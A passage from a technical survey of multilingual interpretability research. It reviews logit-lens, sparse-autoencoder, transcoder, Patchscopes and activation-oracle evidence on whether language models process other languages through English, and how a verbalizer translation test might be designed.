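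$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\lVert \hat{U}h\rVert^2 / \lVert h\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top\rVert_F^2}$$

Here *v* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\hat{U}$ is the unembedding matrix with each token's vector scaled to length 1. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token vectors, and the denominator is the same average between pairs of token vectors. A low value means little of the state lies along the token vectors.

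In the largest model, which has 80 layers, token energy stayed at about 20% through layer 70. The logit lens produced nearly random guesses in the first 40 of those layers and strongly favoured English in the next 30. Token energy rose to 30% only in the last ten layers, where the lens favoured Chinese. So the hidden states that seemed English consisted mostly of something other than the English word. The researchers interpret this as an abstract concept space, in which a concept lies near all the words that can express it, and nearest to the English ones because the model was trained on so much English. English would then be a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

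This interpretation is plausible, but low token energy doesn't establish what the rest of the state contains. It could be a language-neutral concept, or information about the context and the task. The researchers acknowledge that they understand little about how the space is structured.

This experiment also differs from a verbalizer test in where it reads the hidden state. It applied the logit lens at the end of the prompt, where the model was predicting the next word. A verbalizer test usually takes the hidden state at "nuage", a word the model has just received. An English phase while the model predicts its output doesn't prove that one occurs while it processes its input.

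### Nouns, verbs and English steering vectors

Models rarely write single-word answers. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat. The logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in the layers before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". It didn't show English equivalents of "du" and "le".

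To measure this, they had each model generate 720 sentences and checked, for each word, whether its English equivalent appeared among the tokens decoded from earlier layers. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. It often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it seldom appeared for prepositions, determiners and conjunctions. Some words can't be classified, such as "water", which is spelled the same in Dutch and English.

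Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four models, while Schut and colleagues list Gemma as trained only on English. Models with more multilingual training therefore seem to rely less on English in their middle layers. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models rely on English more because they have less room for separate representations. That can't be the main explanation, since Aya has half as many parameters as Llama but relied on English less.

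Their second experiment changed the hidden states instead of only reading them. A steering vector is the difference between two hidden states, such as those for "love" and "hate". Adding that vector to a model's hidden states pushes the output toward love and away from hate. The researchers combined a steering vector for the topic with one for the output language, and counted an output as a success if it was a coherent sentence containing the target word. Topic vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those computed in the output language.

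Schut and colleagues argue that if concepts were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well. If a hidden state is simply a concept part plus a language part, subtracting two French states gives

$$(z_{love} + z_{French}) - (z_{hate} + z_{French}) = z_{love} - z_{hate}$$

In the simplest form of a shared space, subtracting two French states cancels the French part and leaves the same vector that English would give. The English vectors work better, which is evidence against that form. It's weaker evidence that the model uses English as a pivot, because the model may just represent French sentences less precisely. Subtracting two imprecise states would give a worse estimate of the concept, so an English vector would work better even if the concept itself had nothing to do with English.

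Other results in the same paper suggest that languages share a form. Steering vectors for the same concept were fairly similar across languages, though not identical. The researchers also blended the hidden states for "capital of Canada" and its Dutch translation. The model's accuracy on these blends stayed between its accuracies in the two languages, which suggests that both states contain the fact in a compatible form. The models tended to answer in English, however. Schut and colleagues propose that a model may encode a concept in several ways but use only some of them when it writes. If so, a verbalizer could decode a concept from a French hidden state even if the model would not use that concept to write its next French word.

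### Grammatical features that many languages share

The logit lens only detects sharing that takes the form of a word. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared directions in the hidden states. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

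$$x = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \epsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction, also called a feature, and $f_i$ is its strength in this hidden state. The term $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Most strengths are zero, which makes the features easier to interpret than single numbers in the hidden state. For instance, some features respond to plural nouns and others to the past tense.

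The researchers took states from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B for text in 23 languages. They trained a linear probe for each grammatical concept in each language, then found the 32 features with the most influence on each probe. For the same concept, different languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature shared by at least two languages, the average performance of the Llama probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%.

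Shared features also affected what Llama wrote. The researchers could often switch a sentence between singular and plural, or between past and present, by changing the strength of a single feature while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This usually left other grammatical properties unchanged. But they often had to set features far outside their normal range, and some of the resulting text was nonsense.

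The autoencoders learned their features from mostly English text. This may exaggerate the amount of sharing, because a dictionary built from English might have no separate feature for the Turkish plural and would represent it with the nearest English one. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders could rebuild hidden states in other languages, which makes this problem less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

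This result and Schut and colleagues' finding that grammatical words mostly bypass English can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. A feature for definiteness could be active for both "the" and "le" without making the logit lens return "the". Neither result is strong evidence about CLOUD, since a model might share its grammar across languages but not its nouns, or the reverse.

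### Sharing without any English

A more direct test of the English pivot is to train a model without any English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They also trained one model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

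A cross-layer transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder. It learns features that approximate the output of one type of component, the MLPs, across all of a model's layers, so researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. Harrasse and colleagues trained their transcoders on equal amounts of each language, which avoids the problem of a mostly English dictionary. For each feature, they counted the text sequences in each language that activated it and converted the counts into shares $p_l$. The feature's multilingual score is the entropy of these shares:

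$$H = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

After scaling, a feature active only in Arabic scores 0, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. A feature equally active in only two of them scores about 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6, so languages can share representations without it. The other languages also had more features in common with one another (89%) than with English (77% to 84%, rising with the proportion of English in training). If the models processed every language through English, we would expect the other languages to share more features with English than with one another.

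The score measures how evenly a feature is spread across languages, not whether it has a meaning. A feature that responded to every full stop would score close to 1, just as a verbalizer that always returns "a common noun" gets perfect agreement. The researchers therefore also traced which features contributed to specific answers. For prompts such as "Autumn, Winter, Fall, and Spring are the four", the middle layers contained groups of features that were active across languages, but the features that contributed to determiners were mostly specific to one language, which supports Schut and colleagues' finding.

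Language-specific features were concentrated in the early and late layers. A few late ones were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. When the researchers switched these off for one language and added those of another, the correct word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, though making it the top prediction usually required further changes. *LangFIR* (2026) cites a similar finding by Gurgurov and colleagues that language-specific structure appears mainly in later layers.

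The largest model that Harrasse and colleagues trained had about 178 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The rise and fall appeared in Llama-3.2-1B but not in their 4-layer models, so it may depend on a model having enough layers. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that researchers who traced the computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, found components shared by several languages working together with language-specific pathways, and that English often dominated when languages competed.

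### Alignment with English and correct answers

If a model fails to bring a French question into the same form as its English translation, it might answer the French question wrongly. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this across 24 languages, with questions on reading comprehension, story endings and common sense.

They measured alignment separately for each question. Take an English story with two possible endings, "I am a cat. Meow!" and "I am a cat. Woof!", and the French translations of both. The hidden states count as aligned if each English version is more similar to its own translation than to the French version with the other ending. A stricter measure also requires each version, English or French, to be more similar to its translation than to the other version in the same language. For a verbalizer's agreement rates, the basic measure is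 similar to requiring that $A_{same}$ exceed $A_{diff}$, and the stricter one to requiring that it also exceed $A_{lang}$.

At layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9% of the Hindi story questions passed the basic test but only 64.9% passed the stricter one. So for more than a quarter of the questions, the hidden states matched the endings to the right translations, but two different endings in the same language were at least as similar to each other as an ending was to its translation.

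The researchers then compared questions that the model answered correctly in both languages with those it answered correctly only in English. In 30 of 33 comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, alignment was higher for the first group, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results. The comparisons aren't independent, because they apply three measures to the same questions. The direction is consistent, but the association is weaker than the count of 30 suggests.

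Patching gave stronger evidence. The researchers took 148 reading questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in Italian, and copied the hidden state near the end of the English prompt into the Italian run at the same layer. At layer 14 of 32, this corrected 68.9% of the answers. The English state might have corrected some answers just by supplying the answer letter, so the researchers also patched in states from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter. For 41.2% of the Italian questions, only the state from the matching English question corrected the answer. In those cases, the English state evidently held something about the content that the Italian run could use but had failed to produce itself.

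This result fits a shared concept space, but it fits a pivot through English equally well, since the Italian run might have failed to convert the question into English. Ravisankar and colleagues measured how well each language aligns with English, but not how well the other languages align with each other. Dumas and colleagues come closer to separating the two explanations with patching experiments that average a concept's hidden states across languages.

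Alignment was higher for languages such as Spanish and German than for Hindi and Thai. Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.3% of the reading questions correctly in English but 55.4% in both Hindi and Thai. In a translation test with this model, some of the disagreement between the English and Thai results would probably come from the model's poor comprehension of Thai.

### Whether the English comes from the logit lens

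The most serious objection to the evidence for an English pivot is that the logit lens may favour English. The lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary contains many whole English words, but its tokenizer splits words in most other languages into pieces. A hidden state that was equally close to the word for "flower" in every language might therefore be decoded as "flower" because English has a whole-word token for it.

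The Chinese results of Wendler and colleagues partly test this explanation, because every Chinese word they used was a single token. If split words were the whole explanation, Chinese should have had no English phase. It had little of one in the repetition task, where Chinese rose at least as early as English, but English still came first in the translation and cloze tasks. Having a single token seems to shorten the English phase without removing it.

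A subtler version of the objection is harder to answer. The logit lens measures how closely a hidden state lines up with each token's vector. English tokens appeared far more often in training, so their vectors may be better matched to the concepts they express. A concept biased towards English would give the same measurement, so the lens can't show which explanation is right.

One response is to use the tuned lens instead, which adds a small trained conversion at each layer so that the hidden state predicts the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided it because, if the final output is Chinese, a lens trained to predict that output will learn to turn English-like states into Chinese words. The results will then show no detour through English, even if there is one.

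*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares these instruments on open-ended text. In the later layers, the ordinary logit lens assigned more probability to English, while the tuned lens and a statistical model based directly on the hidden states assigned more to the languages of the task. The comparison left out cases where English was the source or target language, so English had no obvious reason to appear. The paper also warns that the tuned lens may partly shift the evidence toward the final language, a problem Wendler and colleagues foresaw. The amount of English in the middle layers is therefore quite uncertain, and estimates from the ordinary logit lens alone are probably too high.

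Results can also depend on how researchers identify the language of decoded text. Many word pieces occur in several languages, so *LinguaMap* (2026) identifies the language from whole decoded words instead of single tokens. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports only "English" and "non-English" because Japanese and Chinese share many characters.

The English phase isn't purely a product of the logit lens, though. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses both the logit lens and activation patching on the same translation prompts. When a model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words such as "the" rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. Patching located the start of this change at the same layers. The paper's interpretation is that the model defaults to English and other widely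 used languages written in the Latin alphabet, then overrides that default in later layers. Patching doesn't depend on the vocabulary the way the logit lens does, so the agreement makes the lens result more credible. But the source text was in English, which could account for some of the English.

Comparing models also helps, because the lens stays the same while the training changes. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, the logit lens shifted to English earlier in Qwen-3 than in Swallow, a model with additional training on Japanese. Schut and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues, who found that Swallow and another model, LLM-jp, are centred on Japanese. If there is a pivot, it seems to be the language that dominates the training data, which need not be English. The models may also have different vocabularies, so this comparison doesn't fully remove the objection.

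The same objection applies to the Jacobian lens, which also returns vocabulary tokens, and to verbalizers trained to write in English.

### Newer and more multilingual models

Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, depends less on English than Llama 2 does. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measures how much concept activity overlaps between English and Mandarin sentences, in both matching and shuffled pairs. In Qwen3-4B, the overlap was 0.245 for matching pairs and 0.196 for shuffled ones. This difference of 0.049 was about twice as large as in Llama. GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, showed almost no difference.

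This is good evidence that models with more multilingual training share more concepts across languages. Still, 80% of the overlap in Qwen3-4B remained when the pairs were shuffled so that the sentences were unrelated. Without that control, a researcher could have mistaken all of the overlap for shared meaning. The difference between translations and shuffled pairs also didn't grow with model size, and was slightly smaller in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-4B.

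Other evidence suggests that the shared space is not neutral. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares how 40 models represent English concepts such as "wedding dress". Some of the models learned only English, and the others learned English and one of eight other languages. In all 32 comparisons, bilingual models differed more from English-only models than English-only models with different random starting points differed from each other. Some languages moved the same concept in opposite directions.

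So a model's other languages also influence its English. This needn't reduce agreement in a translation test, which compares languages within one model. But a verbalizer could give different, correct descriptions of "wedding dress" in two models because one had learned Chinese and the other German. Researchers still know little about how a shared space develops during training, partly because, as *When Meanings Meet* (2026) notes, developers rarely release intermediate versions of their best multilingual models.

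### What each position predicts for a verbalizer

The evidence fits the view that languages share concepts to varying degrees better than the view that models always work through English. Models can share representations across languages without English, and internal states that look English contain much more than an English word. But most of these experiments covered common words, grammar or small models, and none tested a trained verbalizer, so the predictions in this table are inferences.

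| | English pivot | Shared concept space | Separate representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Low agreement while the model assembles words | Low agreement while the model assembles words | Low agreement |
| Middle layers | High agreement, but with the ambiguities of English words | High agreement, with distinctions that English lacks still present | Accurate descriptions that often don't match |
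| Late layers | Descriptions drift toward the next word and its language | Descriptions drift toward the next word and its language | Descriptions drift further apart |
| Little training data | Errors from failed conversion into English | Vague or wrong concepts | Low agreement and low accuracy |

Ordinary concrete nouns such as "cloud" and "nuage" can't distinguish the English pivot from the shared space, because both predict nearly the same result. Foreign words that split the meaning of a single English word might. English uses "know" for both facts and people, while French has "savoir" for knowing a fact and "connaître" for knowing a person, and German makes a similar distinction with "wissen" and "kennen". If the model converted each word into "know" and kept nothing else, a verbalizer should describe all four the same way. If the model used a shared concept space, the description of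 "savoir" should match that of "wissen" better than that of "kennen". The verbalizer would have to return phrases, because a method that returns single English tokens could only produce "know" in either case.

Ambiguous English words can help test whether a model processes other languages through English. Descriptions of the German word "Wolke" that mention data storage would suggest that the model had passed through the English word "cloud", provided the verbalizer didn't add the association itself.

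French and German can each agree with English more than they agree with each other even if the model doesn't use English as a pivot, so checking for this pattern, though seemingly simpler, wouldn't establish that it does. Suppose a model forms the right concept for 95% of English words and 80% of French and German ones, with independent errors and accurate descriptions. English and French would match about 76% of the time and French and German only 64%, because the model is better at English.

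The best layer to test probably varies between models. In the largest Llama 2, the concept phase lasted from about halfway through the model until shortly before the end, so a verbalizer that reads two-thirds of the way through would fall inside it. In the Qwen3 models, the overlap between English and Mandarin peaked at layers 7 to 10, within the first quarter of each model. A verbalizer that reads two-thirds of the way through Qwen3 might find much less overlap, even though the model represented the two sentences similarly in earlier layers. The test should therefore include at least one earlier layer if the verbalizer can read it.

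Both main positions predict lower agreement for languages with little training data, such as Estonian in Llama 2. They differ more on what happens as training data grows. If all languages share one concept space, agreement between French and English should rise until it is about as high as agreement between two English paraphrases. If models rely on English mainly for languages they handle poorly, as the low figure for Aya suggests, French hidden states could become less like English ones as the model improves at French. A verbalizer trained mostly on English text might then describe French text less well in a model that is better at French.

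## Reading a concept by patching it into a prompt in another language

Patchscopes lets a researcher patch a hidden state into a prompt in a different language from the original text, which is much like a translation test. In the published experiment closest to such a test, Dumas and colleagues moved concepts between translation prompts in different languages, then had the model define them.

### How Patchscopes works

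Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe four steps:

1. Run the subject model on a source prompt and save the hidden state at one position and layer.
2. Transform the saved state if necessary, for example to fit a different model.
3. Run the same model, or another one, on a target prompt that contains a placeholder such as "x".
4. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one and let the model continue writing.

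In symbols, with a bar for the target run, the replacement is

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f\left(h_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where *i* and *ℓ* are the position and layer of the saved state, the starred letters are the position and layer where it goes, and *f* is the optional transformation. The logit lens is the special case in which *f* changes nothing and the state goes straight to the last layer.

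The target prompt determines the kind of answer. "The largest city in x" asks for one fact, while a list of names with descriptions, ending in "x", asks for a description. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used such a list to follow the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" through the early layers of Vicuna 13B. States from the first two layers gave "Country in the United Kingdom", the state from layer 5 gave the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and the state from layer 6 identified Diana.

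In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Patchscopes was significantly more accurate than linear probes on six of twelve tasks and significantly less accurate on one. For naming a country's currency, it scored 51.0% and the probe scored 17.7%. The comparison somewhat favored Patchscopes, because an answer counted as correct if any target layer produced the right word within 20 tokens. Many of the probes also had very few training examples.

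A correct answer doesn't prove that the hidden state contained the answer, because the layers after the patch can add information. If the state for "United States" produces "New York City", the model may have looked up the city after the patch. In a translation test, an early state at "nuage" might contain little more than the French spelling. The layers after the patch could translate it, and the description would match the one for "cloud" even though the two states shared no concept. Agreement between readings from early layers is therefore weak evidence of a shared representation.

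The placeholder "x" can also interfere with the description if the patch goes into a late layer, because the model can still draw on the states for "x" from earlier layers as it writes. In the Vicuna experiment, descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less similar. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that leftover information about "x" caused the decline. A researcher who saw the same decline in a translation test might wrongly conclude that the concept had disappeared from the state.

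### Patching at the end of a translation prompt

Dumas and colleagues began with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Their source prompt gave five examples of German words with Italian translations, then a new German word, such as "Buch" (book), and an opening quotation mark for its Italian translation. The target prompt had the same format but translated French to Chinese and ended with a different concept, such as LEMON. They copied the hidden state at the final quotation mark from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time, and measured the probability of each concept in each output language. They repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts.

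| Layer of the patch | Favoured answer | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | The output language |
| 16–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

The boundary between the last two ranges is approximate. The paper's text includes layer 16 in both, while a diagram starts the last range at layer 17. Dumas and colleagues think the concept arrives gradually over layers 16 to 20. They give the probabilities only as plotted curves, so the layer ranges are the most exact result available.

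The answer "limone" is the most informative, because it is not the correct answer to either prompt. The model must have combined the output language from the copied state with the concept from the French prompt. At these layers, the end of the prompt evidently contains the language of the answer but not yet the answer itself. The probability of "limone" rose less in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, possibly because the language and the concept arrive at layers that are closer together in those models.

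To find out what the state contains before layer 12, the researchers copied it from prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages. These prompts contained nothing to translate, yet patching at layers 0 to 11 didn't reduce the model's accuracy on the French-to-Chinese task. The early state probably contains only a marker for where the answer should go.

They then checked the later layers with Patchscopes, using a target prompt that makes the model repeat a word. The source concept became readable from about layer 16, which agrees with the first experiment. The input was the German "Buch", but the concept came out as the Italian "libro", the word the model was about to write.

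Readings taken from the end of a prompt can differ because the model is about to answer in different languages, even when the concept is the same. For example, a description of the layer-13 state could be accurate even if it mentions Italian but no book.

### Averaging a concept over several languages

The first experiment is compatible with two accounts of how the model translates. In one, the model represents the concept independently of language and chooses the Italian or Chinese word at the end. In the other, it has separate versions of BOOK for German, French and other languages, and converts directly from one to another. In both accounts, the model could represent the output language before the concept.

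To tell these accounts apart, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch from the end of the prompt to the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced the state there at a chosen layer and at every later layer, because the concept seems to reach the end of the prompt over several layers. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model wrote the source concept in the target language, such as "书", the Chinese for "book". When they started at layer 16 or later, it went back to "lemon", presumably because that concept had already reached the end of the prompt.

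That result also fits both accounts. The model could have converted a German version of BOOK directly into Chinese. So the researchers replaced the single state with an average over several languages. Under the additive model, in which each state is a concept part plus a language part, the average over *k* languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

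Averaging leaves the concept part at full strength because it is the same in every term, while the language parts differ and partly cancel. If there are five language parts, equally long and at right angles to one another, their average is about 45% as long as any one of them, so the model should still recognise BOOK.

If the concept is entangled with the language, the German, Dutch and Russian states for "book" have no common part for averaging to preserve, so their average is a mixture of unrelated vectors. Dumas and colleagues argue that the model could not use this mixture, so the probability of the correct answer should drop.

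They averaged over five source prompts, which translated from German to Italian, Dutch to Finnish, Chinese to Spanish, Spanish to Russian and Russian to Korean. The target prompt still translated from French to Chinese. The probability of the source concept in Chinese was higher than when patching from the German-to-Italian prompt alone.

To check whether averaging helped only by removing noise, the researchers also averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words. This didn't raise the probability, so the benefit came from varying the languages. Their explanation is that the model may fail to recognise a word in one language but recognise its translation in another, so the average works like a majority vote. If the model doesn't recognise a German word, more German prompts wouldn't help.

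However, the main comparison is flawed because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. One of the five states therefore came from the Chinese word itself, which the single German-to-Italian prompt did not include. Some of the improvement could come from the model recovering that word. The control with five German prompts doesn't rule this out, because none of them contained any Chinese.

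The prediction for entangled concepts is also less certain than it looks. A mixture of five language-specific states contains only a fifth of each, but if the model can convert each state into Chinese, the five weak signals for the same answer might add up to a strong one. Passing the test is evidence against entanglement in which the languages interfere with each other, but a model with separate representations that all lead to the same word might also pass.

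Averaging also improved the results in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. The paper again shows the size of the improvement only in graphs.

### A larger version of the averaging test

*When Meanings Meet* fixes the problem with Chinese. It applies the averaging test to EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages, at 26 points during the model's training, using 398 noun concepts. The source languages exclude English and both languages of the target prompt. For a French-to-English target, that leaves seven languages and 42 input-output language pairs to average over. The paper also requires the whole translated word to be correct, whereas Dumas and colleagues checked only its first token, which can't distinguish "organ" from "organizer".

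For most language pairs, patching in the average gave the right word at least as often as asking the model to translate the word normally. The gains were largest when the answer was in English, even though the average included no English. This makes it much less likely that Dumas and colleagues' result came mainly from the Chinese word.

The researchers compared the average over other languages with states from a task in which the model only copied English words. If the model stored concepts in English, these states should have worked best. For answers in Chinese and Russian, they worked no better than the average, and sometimes worse. This is some evidence against an English pivot. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the English states came from a single prompt and weren't averaged to remove errors.

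For someone testing a verbalizer, the most useful part of the study is a manual check of the model's outputs by native speakers, which showed that some of the apparent improvement had little to do with better translation. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model could answer "avocado", which counted as an error because the answer key listed "attorney". After patching, it answered "attorney", because the other languages have different words for the two meanings and averaging left only the "lawyer" meaning. Patching also led the model to translate the French "tour" as "tower" instead of copying it unchanged into English.

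Averaging therefore removes the differences that a translation test is supposed to detect. A verbalizer's description of "avocat" might mention fruit when its description of "attorney" doesn't, and this would be correct because "avocat" also means "avocado". A description of the average would hide that difference.

Many of the remaining errors were near misses, such as "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt". Patching gave wrong answers more often for the least frequent English words, and in French and Spanish it did worse on these words than ordinary translation did. The shared representation seems to be less reliable for rare concepts, so testing on common nouns probably overstates its reliability.

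### Writing definitions from averaged states

Dumas and colleagues also tested whether a model could describe an averaged state in a sentence, which is the part of their work most like using a verbalizer. They gave the model a prompt that listed words with their definitions, such as "apple" followed by "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ended with a new word for the model to define. They replaced the hidden states at that word with averaged states for a different concept and let the model write. The concepts came from the same list of 200 picturable words.

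The averaged states came either from translation prompts or from definition prompts in several languages. For English definitions, for example, the definition prompts were in Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean. The researchers compared the results with four baselines:

- a definition chosen at random from BabelNet
- the definition the model wrote when it saw the word normally, in the language of the prompt
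- the definition it wrote when the prompt contained the word in a foreign language, such as the Spanish "hormiga" (ant) in an English prompt
- the word itself, with no definition.

They scored each text by its embedding similarity to the BabelNet definitions. Repeating the word is a useful baseline because a text can score fairly high just by naming the concept.

In English, French and Chinese, the definitions from patched states were about as good as those the model wrote when it saw the word normally, and sometimes better. Averaging over languages gave slightly better results than using one language. It made little difference whether the states came from translation or definition prompts, which suggests that the model builds a similar representation of a concept for both tasks. The same trends appeared in Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The similarity scores appear only in charts, so it's hard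 to tell how much averaging helped.

The French results are less informative about averaging over languages. All the translation prompts for French used English as the input language, so those averages combined several states for the same English word. The definition prompts did use a different language each time.

An ordinary verbalizer also has a harder task than the model had here. It usually gets the state from one layer, whereas Dumas and colleagues replaced the state at every layer, so the model could use whichever layer helped most. The experiment doesn't show which layers contained enough information to write the definition, or whether one two-thirds of the way through would have been enough. The translation experiments don't settle this either. After about layer 16, the model no longer moves the concept from the word's position to the end of the prompt, so the concept could remain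 at the word's position or disappear without affecting the answer.

### Why a good average doesn't imply agreement

These experiments provide good evidence that several models represent common nouns in a way that works across languages. They don't show that separate readings from each language would agree, because an average can be much more accurate than the individual states that went into it.

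Suppose, with invented numbers, that readings from five languages each name the right concept 60% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that wrong answers never match. Readings from any two languages then agree only 36% of the time. But the most common answer among the five is correct whenever at least two readings are correct, which happens 91% of the time. Averaging hidden states can similarly hide how unreliable the readings from individual languages are, although it isn't literally a vote.

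A real translation test would skip the averaging, patch the state from each language separately into the same definition prompt, and compare the definitions with one another. Dumas and colleagues had nearly everything needed for this test, but they compared the definitions with dictionary entries and reported average similarity. Those averages don't show how often the German and Korean states for ANT lead to definitions of the same thing.

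The kind of concept matters too. Nearly every language has a word for "ant" with much the same meaning. An abstract word such as "freedom" has more varied uses and associations, so its representation could depend more on the language. *When Meanings Meet* used a more varied list, but it contained only nouns. To describe a whole sentence about a negotiation, a verbalizer would also have to express who did what to whom, which none of the averaging experiments tested.

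### Whether the language or the content arrives first

In the translation experiments, the output language reached the end of the prompt before the concept did. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan et al., 2024) found what seems to be the opposite order when models recall facts. The study used XGLM and EuroLLM, which are built like Llama, and mT5, which processes its input in a separate encoder before generating output.

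At some middle layers, copying the last hidden state from the English prompt "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt asking for France's official language made XGLM and EuroLLM answer "París", with the Spanish accent. The copied state changed the question from language to capital but left the answer in Spanish, so at those layers it already encoded the request for a capital but not yet the output language.

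Next, they copied the English state into a Spanish prompt about the capital of Germany. When they patched at certain layers, the models answered "Berlin" in its English spelling instead of "Berlín". At those layers, the state already contained the output language, but the models still took the country from the Spanish prompt. The copied state contained the answer "Paris" only in later layers. In mT5, the question and the language appeared in the state at about the same time, so the order may depend on how the model is built.

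The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In factual recall, the type of question appears first, then the output language, then the answer. Every translation prompt asks the same type of question, so Dumas and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect when that information appeared. Their "concept" is more like the answer than the type of question, and in both studies the answer comes after the output language. Fierro and colleagues suggest a similar reading, in which the last state contains an instruction that the model then applies to the word or country in the prompt.

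*Language Defaults Before Content* extends this to whole sentences. It uses sentences that Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copies the last hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one. To separate language from content, it also tests a state from an unrelated sentence and the average state over all the successful prompts.

At layer 16, all of these switched the output to English about equally well. The matching sentence and the unrelated one both raised the similarity to the correct English translation by 28.5 points. At layer 17, the matching sentence raised it by 36.1 points and the unrelated one by 31.8. The content therefore took effect one layer after the default to English. When the answer had to be in another language, such as Swedish, the output language was settled only around layer 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B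 showed the same order at different depths.

The researchers also tried adding a single vector, the average difference between successful and failing prompts, to the existing state. At layer 16, this switched the output to English as effectively as replacing the whole state. The additive model predicts this result because it treats language as a part added to everything else. The additive model works less well for closely related languages. Patching changed the output from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish in at most 12% of cases, so much of that choice must depend on something other than the last hidden state.

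This is a further reason to read at the last token of the word. At the end of a prompt, the state can contain the content at one layer but not at the layer before it. If a verbalizer can read only from the end, the researcher should first use patching to find the layer where the content arrives in each language. Otherwise, even a perfect verbalizer could give different readings for French and English because the French state was read just before the content arrived and the English state just after.

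## How trained verbalizers and the Jacobian lens respond to language

Patchscopes uses a model with no special training in describing hidden states. Activation oracles and NLAs learn to describe hidden states from examples, so their descriptions can depend on the language of those examples as well as on the hidden state. The Jacobian lens needs no such training, but researchers compute it by averaging over a collection of texts, so its results may also depend on the language of those texts.

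There is no systematic test on translation sets, so the evidence consists of smaller results about language, mostly from research on other topics.

### How an activation oracle receives a hidden state

Karvonen and colleagues give an oracle a prompt that contains the number of the layer the hidden states came from, one placeholder token for each state, and a question in ordinary words. After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved state to the oracle's own state at the placeholder:

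$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $v_i$ is the saved state and $h_i$ is the oracle's own state. The scaling makes the two equally long, so the oracle receives the direction of the saved state but not its length. Patchscopes replaces the placeholder's state instead of adding to it. When the researchers tried replacement at this layer, the states at the placeholders grew by a factor of 100,000 during training.

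For the open models, the oracle is the subject model plus a small set of trained weights, so it presumably keeps the subject model's knowledge of French and German. The saved state also enters very early, which leaves nearly all of the oracle's layers to process it. An oracle might therefore translate "nuage" itself, as Patchscopes might, even if the subject model had not yet formed the concept.

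There is some evidence that oracles can't easily work out the meaning from the bare words. On classification tasks, they performed well with states from 25% to 75% of the way through the subject model, including two depths not used in training. They performed much worse with states from 0% and 10%. An oracle that could infer meaning from the words alone should have done better with these early states. But the oracles had never trained on states from such early layers, and that alone could explain the drop.

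The range of usable layers is an advantage in a translation test. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B, one of the models in which the overlap between English and Mandarin peaks within the first quarter of the layers. A researcher could compare the oracle's agreement rates at 25%, 50% and 75% depth to see whether they fall as the overlap does.

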